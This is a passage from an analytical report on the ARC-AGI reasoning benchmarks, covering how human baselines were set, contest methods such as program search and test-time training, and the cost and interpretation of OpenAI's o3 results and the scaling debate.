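Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. If fewer did, the designers watched recordings to find where people got stuck, then revised the game.

In the results ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Averaged across games, the completion rate is 45%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players reached the end, though many got close. In the hardest game, ten of the 14 completed at least six of the nine levels.

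### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 with the statement "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is the share of games that at least two testers finished, not the average tester's score. It was bound to be 100%, because the foundation had already dropped or revised every game that fewer than two testers finished. The Decoder pointed out at launch that the two scores weren't on the same scale, since the AI score also depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline.

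The two-person rule requires little. If each of ten testers independently had a 30% chance of finishing a game, there would be about an 85% chance that at least two of them finished it.

```
Nobody finishes:       0.7^10              = 0.028
Exactly one finishes:  10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9    = 0.121
At least two finish:   1 − 0.028 − 0.121   = 0.851
```

A game that each person has a 30% chance of finishing passes about 85% of the time. If the chance is 20%, it passes 62% of the time, and at 10%, 26%. A test made up entirely of games with a 30% chance would be "100% solvable by humans", even though the average person would finish three in ten.

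The rule also inflates the published averages. A game that only one person in ten can finish will sometimes get two successes by luck and enter the collection with a recorded success rate of at least 20%, twice the true rate. The foundation uses the same plays to select games and to report how people did on them, so the 42% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for new players. The ARC-AGI-2 averages have the same problem if they come from the sessions used to choose the tasks.

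On a discussion forum, the user momom2 called the 100% figure "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their data to get the result they wanted. The user estimated from the foundation's graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The accusation is too strong, because the foundation published its rule and a test needs some evidence that its tasks are possible. The headline is still misleading, because it compares a condition for including a game with a model's measured score.

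### Which human score to compare with AI

ARC Prize says it uses people as its reference point because the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence. Chollet wrote in his forum post that it tests ordinary people, whereas many other AI tests use experts with PhDs as their baseline. The two-person rule is meant to ensure that people can solve every task. For the action baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 score, ARC Prize first used the second-best player and then switched to the median of those who finished a level, so that one lucky run would not set the standard.

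These are good reasons, but the designers' figures suit different purposes. A panel result is useful for checking whether a task is fair, because it shows that a model failed at something people can do. It should not be compared with a single model's score unless the answers of about ten models are pooled too. To support a claim that a model does better than ordinary people, its score should be compared with the average person's, under the same number of tries and on tasks of similar difficulty. A claim that a model has matched human ability on the test needs a higher standard, the score of one capable person who has attempted the whole set.

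| Human score | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60.2% (public evaluation tasks, two tries) | 60% (semi-private tasks, two tries) | 42% of plays finished (public games) |
| One capable person | 97% and 98% (private tasks) | No published score | No published score |
| Panel | 97.8% (at least one person, two tries) | 100% (at least two people, two tries) | 100% (at least two people) |

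The 42% for ARC-AGI-3 is a completion rate. It can be compared with the share of games a model finishes, but not with a model's official score, which also depends on efficiency.

The 85% prize threshold doesn't match any of these human scores. On both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, it is about 25 points above the average person's score. On ARC-AGI-1, it is also 12 points below the score of the weaker of the two early testers. Two testers worked through every ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task, but Chollet and colleagues did not report how many each got right, so there is no equivalent expert score for that benchmark.

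## Contests and language models on ARC-AGI-1, 2020 to 2024

After 2019, researchers tried two main approaches to ARC-AGI-1. Contest teams wrote programs that solved hidden tasks offline with little computing power. Other researchers gave the puzzles to commercial language models, which developers were making much larger. The best contest score rose from about 20% to about 55% in four years, while the best language model that answered directly reached 14%.

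| Period | Best contest score (private tasks) | Language models answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20.6% | GPT-3: 0% |
| 2022 to mid-2024 | 34% | GPT-4: near 0% |
| Second half of 2024 | 53.5%, or 55.5% with an entry whose makers kept the code private | GPT-4o: 5%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 14% (semi-private tasks) |

### The 2020 contest

The organisers of the first Kaggle contest were confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 hidden tasks, according to *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, a commentary on the website of the software company Weights & Biases. Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as Icecuber, solved 21. His official score was 20.6%, which is 21 out of 102, so the contest probably counted test grids rather than tasks.

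Wind's program used no machine learning. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe how it worked:

1. The program relabels the colours in a standard way and estimates the size of the output grid.
2. It has a library of 42 operations that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it, recolouring it or filling in the inside of a shape. Some operations come in several variants, such as one for each colour to erase, which makes 142 in all.
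3. It applies every variant to all the example inputs and the test input at once. It then applies every variant to the results, and continues until it has chains of up to four operations.
4. It stores each distinct result only once. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, for instance, so the program does not extend that chain. It can still end up with as many as ten million candidates.
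5. It looks for a candidate that matches the output grid in every example. If there is one, the program has already computed the matching answer for the test grid.
6. If there is none, it lays partial results on top of one another, choosing those that best match the cells it has not yet explained.
7. It ranks the solutions by simplicity and submits the first three.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee built a similar library, partly from Wind's. One of its operations gives every background cell the colour of its nearest coloured neighbour, and that operation alone solves the toy task from the beginning of this report.

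Longer chains quickly require too much computation. There are 142⁴, or about 407 million, chains of four operations and about 58 billion of five. Operations that take two grids would make the number grow even faster, so Wind combined grids only after the search.

The program also depended on what Wind knew about the puzzles. He designed the library after solving 100 of the public evaluation tasks by hand. The program solved 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 40%, about twice its score on the private ones. Part of the gap may come from the public tasks being easier. Even so, his method is close to what Chollet had described in 2019, a developer putting his own solutions into a program.

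Chollet favoured using a neural network to guide the program search. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tried this by adapting DreamCoder, an existing system that writes programs and trains a network to predict which operations a task is likely to need. The network nearly doubled the number of training tasks that DreamCoder solved in the same time. With an hour of processor time per task, the adapted system solved only 70 of the 400 public training tasks and 18 of the 400 evaluation tasks. Wind's program solved 209 of the training tasks and 160 of the evaluation tasks.

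### Language models that answer directly

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 near 0% and GPT-4o 5%. Base models had been scaled up 10,000-fold over roughly the same years, so these scores were the main evidence that scaling pretraining alone would not solve ARC.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee had tested a wider range of models on the public tasks. They gave each model the grids as rows of digits and scored its first answer. They then rotated or transposed the grids and allowed three tries in all.

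| Model | Evaluation tasks solved, one try (of 400) | Evaluation tasks solved, three tries (of 400) | Output grids of the right size (of 800 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 2 | 2 | 85 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0 | 1 | 201 |
| LLaMA-65B | 5 | 13 | 408 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 13 | 538 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 32 | 567 |

The two LLaMA models give the cleanest comparison in the table because Meta trained them in similar ways. The number in each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions, and the larger model did better on every measure. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee thought the trend would probably continue with models larger than those available, though they could not tell how far. ARC gives no credit for a nearly correct grid, so its scores did not reflect much of this progress. GPT-4 produced a grid of the right size for 71% of the tasks but solved only 8% of the evaluation tasks, even with three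 tries.

The three-try scores also give some support to the objection that language models are bad at reading grids as text. The researchers set each model to give its most likely answer, so a success on a later try came from showing it the puzzle in a different orientation. If a model can solve a puzzle only when the grid is rotated, it can work out the rule, and some of its failures must come from how it reads rows of digits.

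The common "0% to 5%" summary also covers only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a base model from the same period as GPT-4o, scored 14% on the semi-private tasks, nearly three times GPT-4o's score but far below the 34% the best contest program had reached by June 2024.

### Training during the test

The contest programs overtook Wind's by using language models in a different way. MindsAI finished first in the 2023 ARCathon, a contest run by Lab42. MindsAI members Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman later described their method in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). They called it test-time fine-tuning, though most people now call it test-time training.

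MindsAI's program adjusted its language model's parameters for every puzzle, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after its developers have trained it. For a hidden task with three examples, the program set one aside, gave the model the other two, and trained it to produce the missing output. The program already had the correct output, so it could adjust the parameters to make that answer more likely. Setting aside each example in turn gave three practice puzzles.

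The program then makes many variations of these puzzles. Rotating and flipping the grids gives eight orientations, and shuffling the ten colours gives up to 3.6 million versions of each. The program can also change the order of the examples. The model trains briefly on a selection of these variations, then attempts the real test grid.

The program also uses voting. It gives the model the test puzzle in several orientations, turns each answer back to the original position and picks the most common one. This works because a grid can be wrong in many ways, so wrong answers seldom agree.

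Cole and Osman measured what each part added. They ran LongT5, an existing language model that comes in several sizes, on the 100 private tasks for two hours using one graphics processor.

| Model | Direct answer | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on about 10% of their data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, trained on about 10% of their data | 10% | 18% | 26% |
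| Medium, trained on all their data | 5% | 13% | 39% |

An improved version reached 55.5% in the 2024 contest, according to the organisers. Cole and Osman report a best score of 58% on the private tasks.

Chollet worried that developers could beat ARC by generating millions of practice puzzles, and much of MindsAI's training data did consist of artificial puzzles. If the model had simply memorised their solutions, it should have done well without further training, but it scored only 5%. Preparation still clearly mattered. When the models answered directly, the large one did better than the medium one, but with test-time training the medium one scored 13 points higher, probably because it had seen about ten times as much data.

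Cole and Osman argue that practice gives the model general expectations about the puzzles. It learns to prefer simple rules, to check a rule against every example and even to recognise that the grids come in pairs. Under Chollet's definition, this practice counts as experience and lowers the system's skill-acquisition efficiency, whether or not any practice puzzle resembles a hidden one. The methods also transferred poorly to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, where the 2024 contest programs scored in the low single digits, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

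### The 2024 contest

ARC Prize 2024 drew 1,430 teams. Each program had 12 hours on a single graphics processor for 100 tasks, or about seven minutes per task. No team reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. MindsAI had the highest score but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%, and the next two teams both scored 40%.

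The ARChitects used a similar method. According to *The LLM ARChitect*, they retrained a language model on public ARC data before the contest and trained it again on the hidden tasks during the contest. The model proposed several answers to each task, and the program used the model's probability scores to select two. Guillermo Barbadillo, one of the two entrants at 40%, also used test-time training. In *Solution Summary*, published under the name ironbar, he says he trained his model on several related jobs, including learning what a task's input grids look like.

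The difference of two percentage points between MindsAI and the ARChitects, on a set of 100 tasks, is too small to show which method was better. The 13-point gap to third place is more substantial.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

MindsAI's model produced the answer grid directly, which researchers call transduction. Another option is induction, in which the model writes a program for the rule and a computer runs it. For the toy task, the program could be:

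```
def transform(grid):
    colour = max(cell for row in grid for cell in row)
    return [[colour for cell in row] for row in grid]
```

The function finds the highest number in the grid, which is the value of the only cell that isn't background, and fills the grid with it. It gives the correct outputs on the three examples and four 8s on the test grid.

Induction has the advantage that a program, unlike a predicted grid, can be checked against the examples. In the toy task, this check would rule out copying the top left cell everywhere, but not the misleading rule about the left column.

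Induction can also be harder than solving the puzzle directly. A person may see immediately what belongs in a grid and still struggle to write code that handles every case. Cole and Osman tried having their model write programs, but in early trials it did worse than when it predicted the grid directly.

Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and others at Cornell University compared induction and transduction using the same training data and the same kind of model. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the two were good at different tasks. Cole and Osman describe induction as stronger where a rule is precise and symbolic, and transduction as stronger where the solver has to perceive a pattern. Using both is therefore better than using only one.

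A group at MIT led by Ekin Akyürek found that test-time training made a model up to six times as accurate as without it. They reported 53% on the public evaluation tasks with a fairly small model of 8 billion parameters. That figure needs some caution because public tasks are easier and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) notes that the group's artificial training tasks can overlap with the tasks used to evaluate the model.

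The MIT and Cornell groups then combined their systems, trained on 400,000 artificial tasks, and scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

### Commercial models that write many programs

The MIT–Cornell score was on ARC-AGI-Pub, a second leaderboard that ARC Prize ran in 2024. Entries there could use the internet and commercial models, but were limited to 12 hours and $10,000 for 500 tasks ($20 per task).

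The researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a system that asked GPT-4o to write 2,048 programs for each task and ran them all against the examples. It scored 43%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), while GPT-4o answering directly scored 5%.

A model that almost always fails can do well under this method, provided that it is occasionally right. The following calculation treats the programs as independent attempts and assumes that the examples identify a correct one:

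```
Chance that at least one of 2,048 programs is right,
if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance:    1 − 0.999^2048  = 0.87
if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance:   1 − 0.9999^2048 = 0.19
```

Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by roughly the same number of points. This is probably partly because tasks vary enormously in how often the model gets them right, so each doubling lets it solve a few more. ARC Prize estimated that beating ARC-AGI this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. That is nearly 16 more doublings, each of which would add a little under three points if beating the test meant reaching 85%.

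Jeremy Berman scored higher with fewer programs by having the model revise them. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes his procedure, which is modelled on evolution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a batch of programs, and the system ranks them by how many example outputs they reproduce exactly, then by how many individual cells they get right. It shows the model the best programs and their mistakes, asks for improved versions, and repeats the process for up to four generations.

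Selecting only the highest scorers can discard a program that contains a missing idea. If 30 programs solve examples 1 and 2 and one program solves only example 3, that one drops out. Berman therefore also gave the model groups of programs that together solved as many examples as possible. The system wrote up to 500 programs per task and scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own.

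To test whether revision helped, Berman ran two versions of the system on 60 training tasks, each with 200 programs per task. The version that wrote all 200 at once solved 42 tasks, and the version that wrote four generations of 50 solved 45. A difference of three tasks is too small to show that revision helped. Better evidence is that 19 of the 45 solutions came from later generations, although more first attempts might also have solved some of those tasks.

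These results refute the broad claim that no system built on a language model could do well on ARC. Later systems of the same family scored much higher. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites one that reached 79.6% with xAI's Grok 4 and another that reached 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 per task.

The results do not fully support either side of the argument over pretraining scaling. Chollet could point out that neither model came close to these scores without search, which he had said was missing. But the models made the search far more efficient. Wind's program considered up to ten million candidates and solved about a fifth of the private tasks, while Greenblatt needed only 2,048 programs to solve 43% of a similar set. The models' ability to write useful programs came largely from pretraining, so scaling had helped in a way that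 barely showed in their direct-answer scores.

Berman doubted that the approach would lead to AGI. On ARC, a system can test a guess by running it on the examples. Most problems have no such test, and an AI model trained to judge guesses would be guessing too.

### What the sealed contests could measure

ARC Prize limited guesses and computing in its contest to discourage brute force. All entrants had the same budget, so a higher score came from a better program rather than more spending. The tasks stayed secret, except for what teams could infer from the thousands of scores they received.

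The limits also prevented the contest from measuring how methods would perform with more computing and from testing the strongest commercial models. Greenblatt's curve suggests that a larger budget would have raised some scores.

In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private tasks, much higher than the entries scored individually. It did not explain in that post how the ensemble chose its answers. If ARC Prize counted a task as solved whenever any entry solved it, the 81% is a panel score like the 97.8% for people, and no single system could have matched it under the contest's rules without knowing which entry to trust on each task. Either way, the ensemble used many times the computing of one entry, and the entrants had all had the chance to tune their programs to those tasks.

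The ensemble result is better evidence about the test than about any one program. In September, ARC Prize had acknowledged that brute force with no AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1. By December, programs that used little compute could together solve most of the rest, and ARC Prize described the test as saturating. The 2025 contest therefore moved to ARC-AGI-2, on which the winning entry scored 24%, according to ARC Prize.

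### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. ARC Prize tested them with the same prompt it had used for base models.

| Model | Average minutes per task | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
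| Gemini 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.5% | 8% |

o1-preview was a large improvement over GPT-4o. But it solved only four more of the 100 semi-private tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the base models, and the two were about level on the public set. o1-preview also took 14 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

ARC Prize believed that producing and refining a chain of reasoning helped a model adapt to new problems by letting it combine procedures it had learned. It compared this benefit to that of MindsAI's test-time training. But it described the change as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It expected systems like o1 to do better where they could reuse familiar patterns of reasoning, and to keep struggling with problems that required new ones.

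It also argued that a single score could no longer describe a model whose accuracy depends on how long it runs. OpenAI had published a chart showing that o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily as the computing it used grew exponentially, the same pattern Greenblatt had found on ARC. Outsiders could not test whether this held for o1 on ARC, because OpenAI had fixed the amount of reasoning in the released models.

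## The o3 test of December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, its next reasoning model, which gave outsiders their first look at how far extra computing could raise an ARC score. (The company skipped the name o2 to avoid a trademark conflict.) ARC Prize presented the model's ARC-AGI-1 results at the launch event, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. o3 scored up to 87.5% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 18% for o1-preview three months earlier.

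That is above the 85% threshold for the grand prize, but o3 could not enter the sealed contest.

### The run

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two settings. The model made 6 separate attempts, or samples, at each task in the first setting and 1,024 in the second, which used about 172 times as much computing.

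| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Total cost as listed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

On the semi-private tasks, o3 used about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per sample. That is roughly 40,000 English words for a puzzle that most people solve in a few minutes.

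OpenAI did not explain how it turned many samples into one answer. Outside researchers assumed that it chose the most common grid, as MindsAI's contest program did. Unlike Greenblatt's program tests, this method does not independently check the answer.

A toy calculation shows what voting can and cannot do. Suppose the model gets a task right in 10% of its samples, its wrong answers are all different, and it submits its two most common answers. With 6 samples, the right answer usually appears once or not at all:

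```
Appears at least twice, so it wins:         1 − 0.9^6 − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9^5  = 0.11
Appears once, and is one of the two picked: 6 × 0.1 × 0.9^5 × 2/6        = 0.12
Chance of solving the task:                                                0.23
```

With 1,024 samples, the right answer appears about 100 times and is almost certain to win the vote. But if the model makes two particular mistakes more often than it gets the task right, it will submit those mistakes as its two guesses, and extra samples make that more certain.

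On the semi-private tasks, using 172 times as much computing raised the score by 11.8 points and roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the prices now listed, each additional task solved cost about $38,000. On the public tasks, the error rate also roughly halved, from 17.2% to 8.5%, but the larger run used only about 86 times as many tokens. Either each sample was half as long or there were fewer than 1,024 of them, and ARC Prize does not say which.

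A score of about 76% on 100 tasks has a standard error of around four points. The gain from extra samples is too large to be luck, especially since it also appears on the 400 public tasks, but its exact size is uncertain.

At the higher setting, o3 still failed about 9% of the public tasks, and ARC Prize described the failed tasks as straightforward for people. One requires the solver to connect single blue squares with lines and turn any rectangle that a line crosses blue. Chollet saw such failures as signs of "fundamental differences with human intelligence." o3's scores were well above the average person's 60%, but below the two early testers' 97% and 98%.

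### Three prices for the same run

OpenAI was not yet selling o3, so nobody outside the company knew what a run would cost a customer. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the per-token price of another OpenAI model, and it twice changed which model's price it used.

| ARC Prize's estimate | Model used for the price | Price per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
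|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | about $600 | $200 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The per-task figures here come from applying each price to the semi-private token counts. They are close to published figures. Sherwood News reported an original estimate of about $3,400 per puzzle, and Dataconomy reported a rise to about $30,000. Mike Knoop had said that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much test-time compute o3 had used.

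ARC Prize missed the row for the public run with 6 samples in its last update. The listed cost of $66,772 is ten times the $6,677 first published, so it still reflects the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900. As listed, the public run appears to cost $167 per task and the semi-private run $27, though both used 6 samples and similar numbers of tokens per task.

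Whether o3 stayed within ARC-AGI-Pub's $10,000 limit also depends on which price is used. ARC Prize gave the 6-sample run first place on that leaderboard. At the original price, that run cost about $8,700 for the semi-private and public tasks together. The total is about $11,600 at the current price and about $87,000 at the o1-pro price, both over the limit.

ARC Prize's main leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The 1,024-sample run was over that limit at any of these prices, and Sherwood News noticed that it had disappeared from the leaderboard.

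Later comparisons still list the 6-sample run at $20, $27 or $200 per task, depending on when someone copied the figure. The token counts haven't changed, so they are the safer basis for comparing o3 with other systems.

### What the run did not control for

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 tasks) but shared no further details. The rules allowed this, but the training makes it harder to tell how much of the score came from general reasoning and how much from practice with the format. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version without this training, and OpenAI never released the model, so nobody outside the company could run that test later.

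The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it:

- had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public;
- did not offer the amount of test-time compute that the preview had used;
- had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and given it the ability to take in images.

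The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the missing ones wrong, so its true score could be as high as 60%. At the high setting it answered 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not count that result, because the tasks that came back first tended to be the easy ones. If the 63 missing tasks counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%.

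The difference in training on ARC tasks, the smaller computing budget and the tuning for products could each have contributed to the drop from 75.7% to 53%. All three changed at once, so their effects cannot be separated, and the drop does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that training on ARC tasks explained the December result. Customers could not buy the performance announced in December, at least not under the name o3.

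### A new architecture or another kind of scaling

Chollet thought his argument about scaling still held after o3. Writing about the run for ARC Prize, he repeated that an ordinary language model can retrieve stored procedures but cannot combine them into new ones.

Chollet thought o3 could, because its chain of reasoning describes the steps for solving a task and so serves as a program written in ordinary language. He speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains while a second model evaluates which are promising, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves in chess or Go. He also noted that, unlike the programs in the search he had recommended, a chain of reasoning cannot be run as code to check it against the examples. A model has to evaluate it instead, and may do so badly on unfamiliar problems.

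From this he concluded that "architecture is everything". He wrote that training a bigger version of the same model on more data would not have been enough, and that more computing power could not have got these results from GPT-4. The second claim is too strong if it includes test-time compute, since Greenblatt's system had already raised GPT-4o's score to 43%, though that was still far below o3's score.

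Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a simpler explanation in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He thought o3 was one language model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well, and that it used no tree search or separate judge. OpenAI employees had said much the same.

Lambert started from the price of about $5,000 per task, which at o1's rate of $60 per million tokens implies some 80 million tokens per answer. Divided among 1,024 samples, that is about 78,000 tokens each, which one model can write. People had assumed an elaborate search because no model could write 80 million tokens in one go. Lambert also pointed out that OpenAI had used this approach before, since its charts for o1 included results from a majority vote over 64 samples. As o3 came only three months after o1, he thought it was probably the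 same method scaled up, perhaps with a base model two to five times larger.

The token counts in ARC Prize's own table support him:

```
6 samples:      33.5 million / (100 tasks × 6)      = 55,800 tokens per sample
1,024 samples:  5.7 billion  / (100 tasks × 1,024)  = 55,700 tokens per sample
```

Each sample was the same length at both settings, so all of the extra computing on these tasks went into generating more samples. The time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, which suggests that most samples ran in parallel. A search that explored further as its budget grew would probably not produce this pattern. Some kind of search within a sample is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain these numbers.

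Results from later models suggest the same thing. According to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per task. At o3-pro's price, $0.49 buys about 6,000 tokens. Even at a tenth of that price, it buys only about as many tokens as o3 used in one sample. By late 2025, a model could evidently match o3's lower score without making close to a thousand attempts, or even six long ones.

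Chollet could answer that a single long chain of reasoning is itself a search, since the model tries an idea, rejects it and goes back. That is plausible, and it would preserve his central point that a model must do something new at test time to handle a new task. But it would also mean that language models can learn to search through more training, without a separate system to guide them.

Lambert and Chollet disagree partly about what counts as architecture. Lambert means the design of the network and how it produces an answer, which may not have changed at all between o1 and o3. By that definition, o3 shows that the industry had found something else to scale after pretraining. Chollet means the whole approach, including the reasoning phase, which makes reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning a new idea and o3 confirmation that new ideas were necessary.

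Chollet and Patel's friends had disagreed over how hard it would be to add reasoning to language models. If Lambert is right about how o3 worked, Patel's friends were right about the method and a little pessimistic about the timing.

### Doubts about what the score meant

Other critics accepted the score but questioned its significance. Melanie Mitchell published *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) the day after the announcement. She had liked ARC because solving it was supposed to take little or no training on the puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and little computing. She thought the winning programs of the 2024 contest had already broken all three conditions. o3 did not seem to her to use artificial training tasks or extra versions of the examples, but it had trained on ARC tasks and used a huge amount of computing.

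Mitchell first described the 1,024-sample run as brute force, then withdrew the term. She preferred to call it heuristic search because the model uses learned hints about where to look when it generates each chain of reasoning.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes o3's score to knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence, and argues that ARC lets a system succeed by generating large numbers of poor solutions. The argument about poor solutions fits some of the 2024 entries better than it fits o3. o3 solved three quarters of the semi-private tasks with only 6 samples per task, and it received no feedback that would let it test one answer after another. Most of its score therefore cannot have come from mass trial and error over finished answers, although each sample was very long.

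Cheaper models have since weakened the objection about computing, but the objection about training has become harder to settle. By 2025 the public tasks, their solutions and years of discussion about them were on the web, so it is difficult to find a strong model with no exposure to ARC.

Mitchell was most interested in whether o3 had used abstractions that would carry over to other situations. She gave the example of an AI system that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. Its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was. A high ARC score does not rule out a similar failure. Vahdati and colleagues similarly argue that a score is evidence of understanding only alongside evidence of how the system achieved it, because large amounts of test-time compute can imitate abstraction. Settling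 the question requires experiments that test which rules models use, for example by giving them variations on tasks they have solved.

### Did o3 refute the claim about scaling?

o3's result adds to the earlier evidence against the idea that no system built on a language model could solve ARC. But it has little bearing on Chollet's 2019 statement about the techniques of the time, since reasoning models did not exist then. Chollet denied that o3 had general intelligence, and he expected it to do badly on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2.

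ARC Prize's June 2024 slogan, that more scale would not let language models learn new skills, fared worse. Six months later, ARC Prize wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. If Lambert is right, o3 gained this ability largely through more reinforcement learning and test-time compute, both forms of scale. ARC Prize could reply that it had meant scaling pretraining, the usual meaning at the time, but readers had no way to know that the slogan excluded other kinds of scale.

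The claim about pretraining needs different evidence, because o3 combined a base model with reasoning training and many samples. Knoop's list of OpenAI scores, which Lambert reproduced, shows how slowly base models improved and how quickly reasoning models then overtook them:

| OpenAI model | Year | ARC-AGI-1 score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0% | Base |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Base |
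| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2% | Base |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | Base |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 21% | Reasoning |
| o1, high setting | 2024 | 32% | Reasoning |
| o1-pro | 2024 | about 50% | Reasoning |
| o3 preview | 2024 | 76% and 87% | Reasoning |

Base models gained five points in five years, while reasoning models gained more than 60 within a few months. The list mixes test sets, since o1-preview's 21% is its score on the public tasks, but that makes little difference to the pattern.

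OpenAI in effect tested the claim again in February 2025 when it released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, which answered directly without first writing out a chain of reasoning. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 the following month, it listed GPT-4.5 at 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1, about double GPT-4o's score but below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14%. ARC Prize found that typical reasoning models that write a single chain of reasoning levelled off at around 30%.

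So the claim held in the largest test that OpenAI gave it, but this doesn't show that pretraining could never solve ARC. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, just as larger base models had done better in Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's tests. A much larger base model might do considerably better, but developers had little reason to spend the money once reasoning training was giving them faster gains.

No equally clean test of pretraining alone exists for 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still has a category for base models, but its examples, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, date from early 2025. Developers now commonly train one model that can either reason at length or answer immediately. A high score from such a model when it answers immediately would not show what pretraining can do by itself, because the reasoning training may also have improved those answers.

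Pretraining probably also contributed to o3's success. Lambert suspected that o3 had a larger base model than o1. He quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who recalled that his team originally scaled up models because smaller ones weren't clever enough to learn from human feedback. Reasoning training may also need a capable base model. If so, Chollet was right that a bigger base model was not enough, but wrong if he meant that scaling did not help at all with solving new problems.

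### ARC-AGI-1 after o3

ARC-AGI-1 remained a useful test of the best models for about another year. The cost of reaching a given score fell even faster than scores rose.

| Date | Model | Semi-private score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
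| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Within eleven months, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched o3's lower score at about a fiftieth of the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat o3's higher score by more than ten points, at a cost nearly 9,000 times lower. These ratios use the $80 token price for o3. With the o1-pro price, the second ratio would be about 66,000, so the size of the fall depends partly on which price is used. At any of the three prices, the cost of a strong model fell from several times that of a human solver, which Chollet had put at roughly $5 per task, to about a tenth of it.

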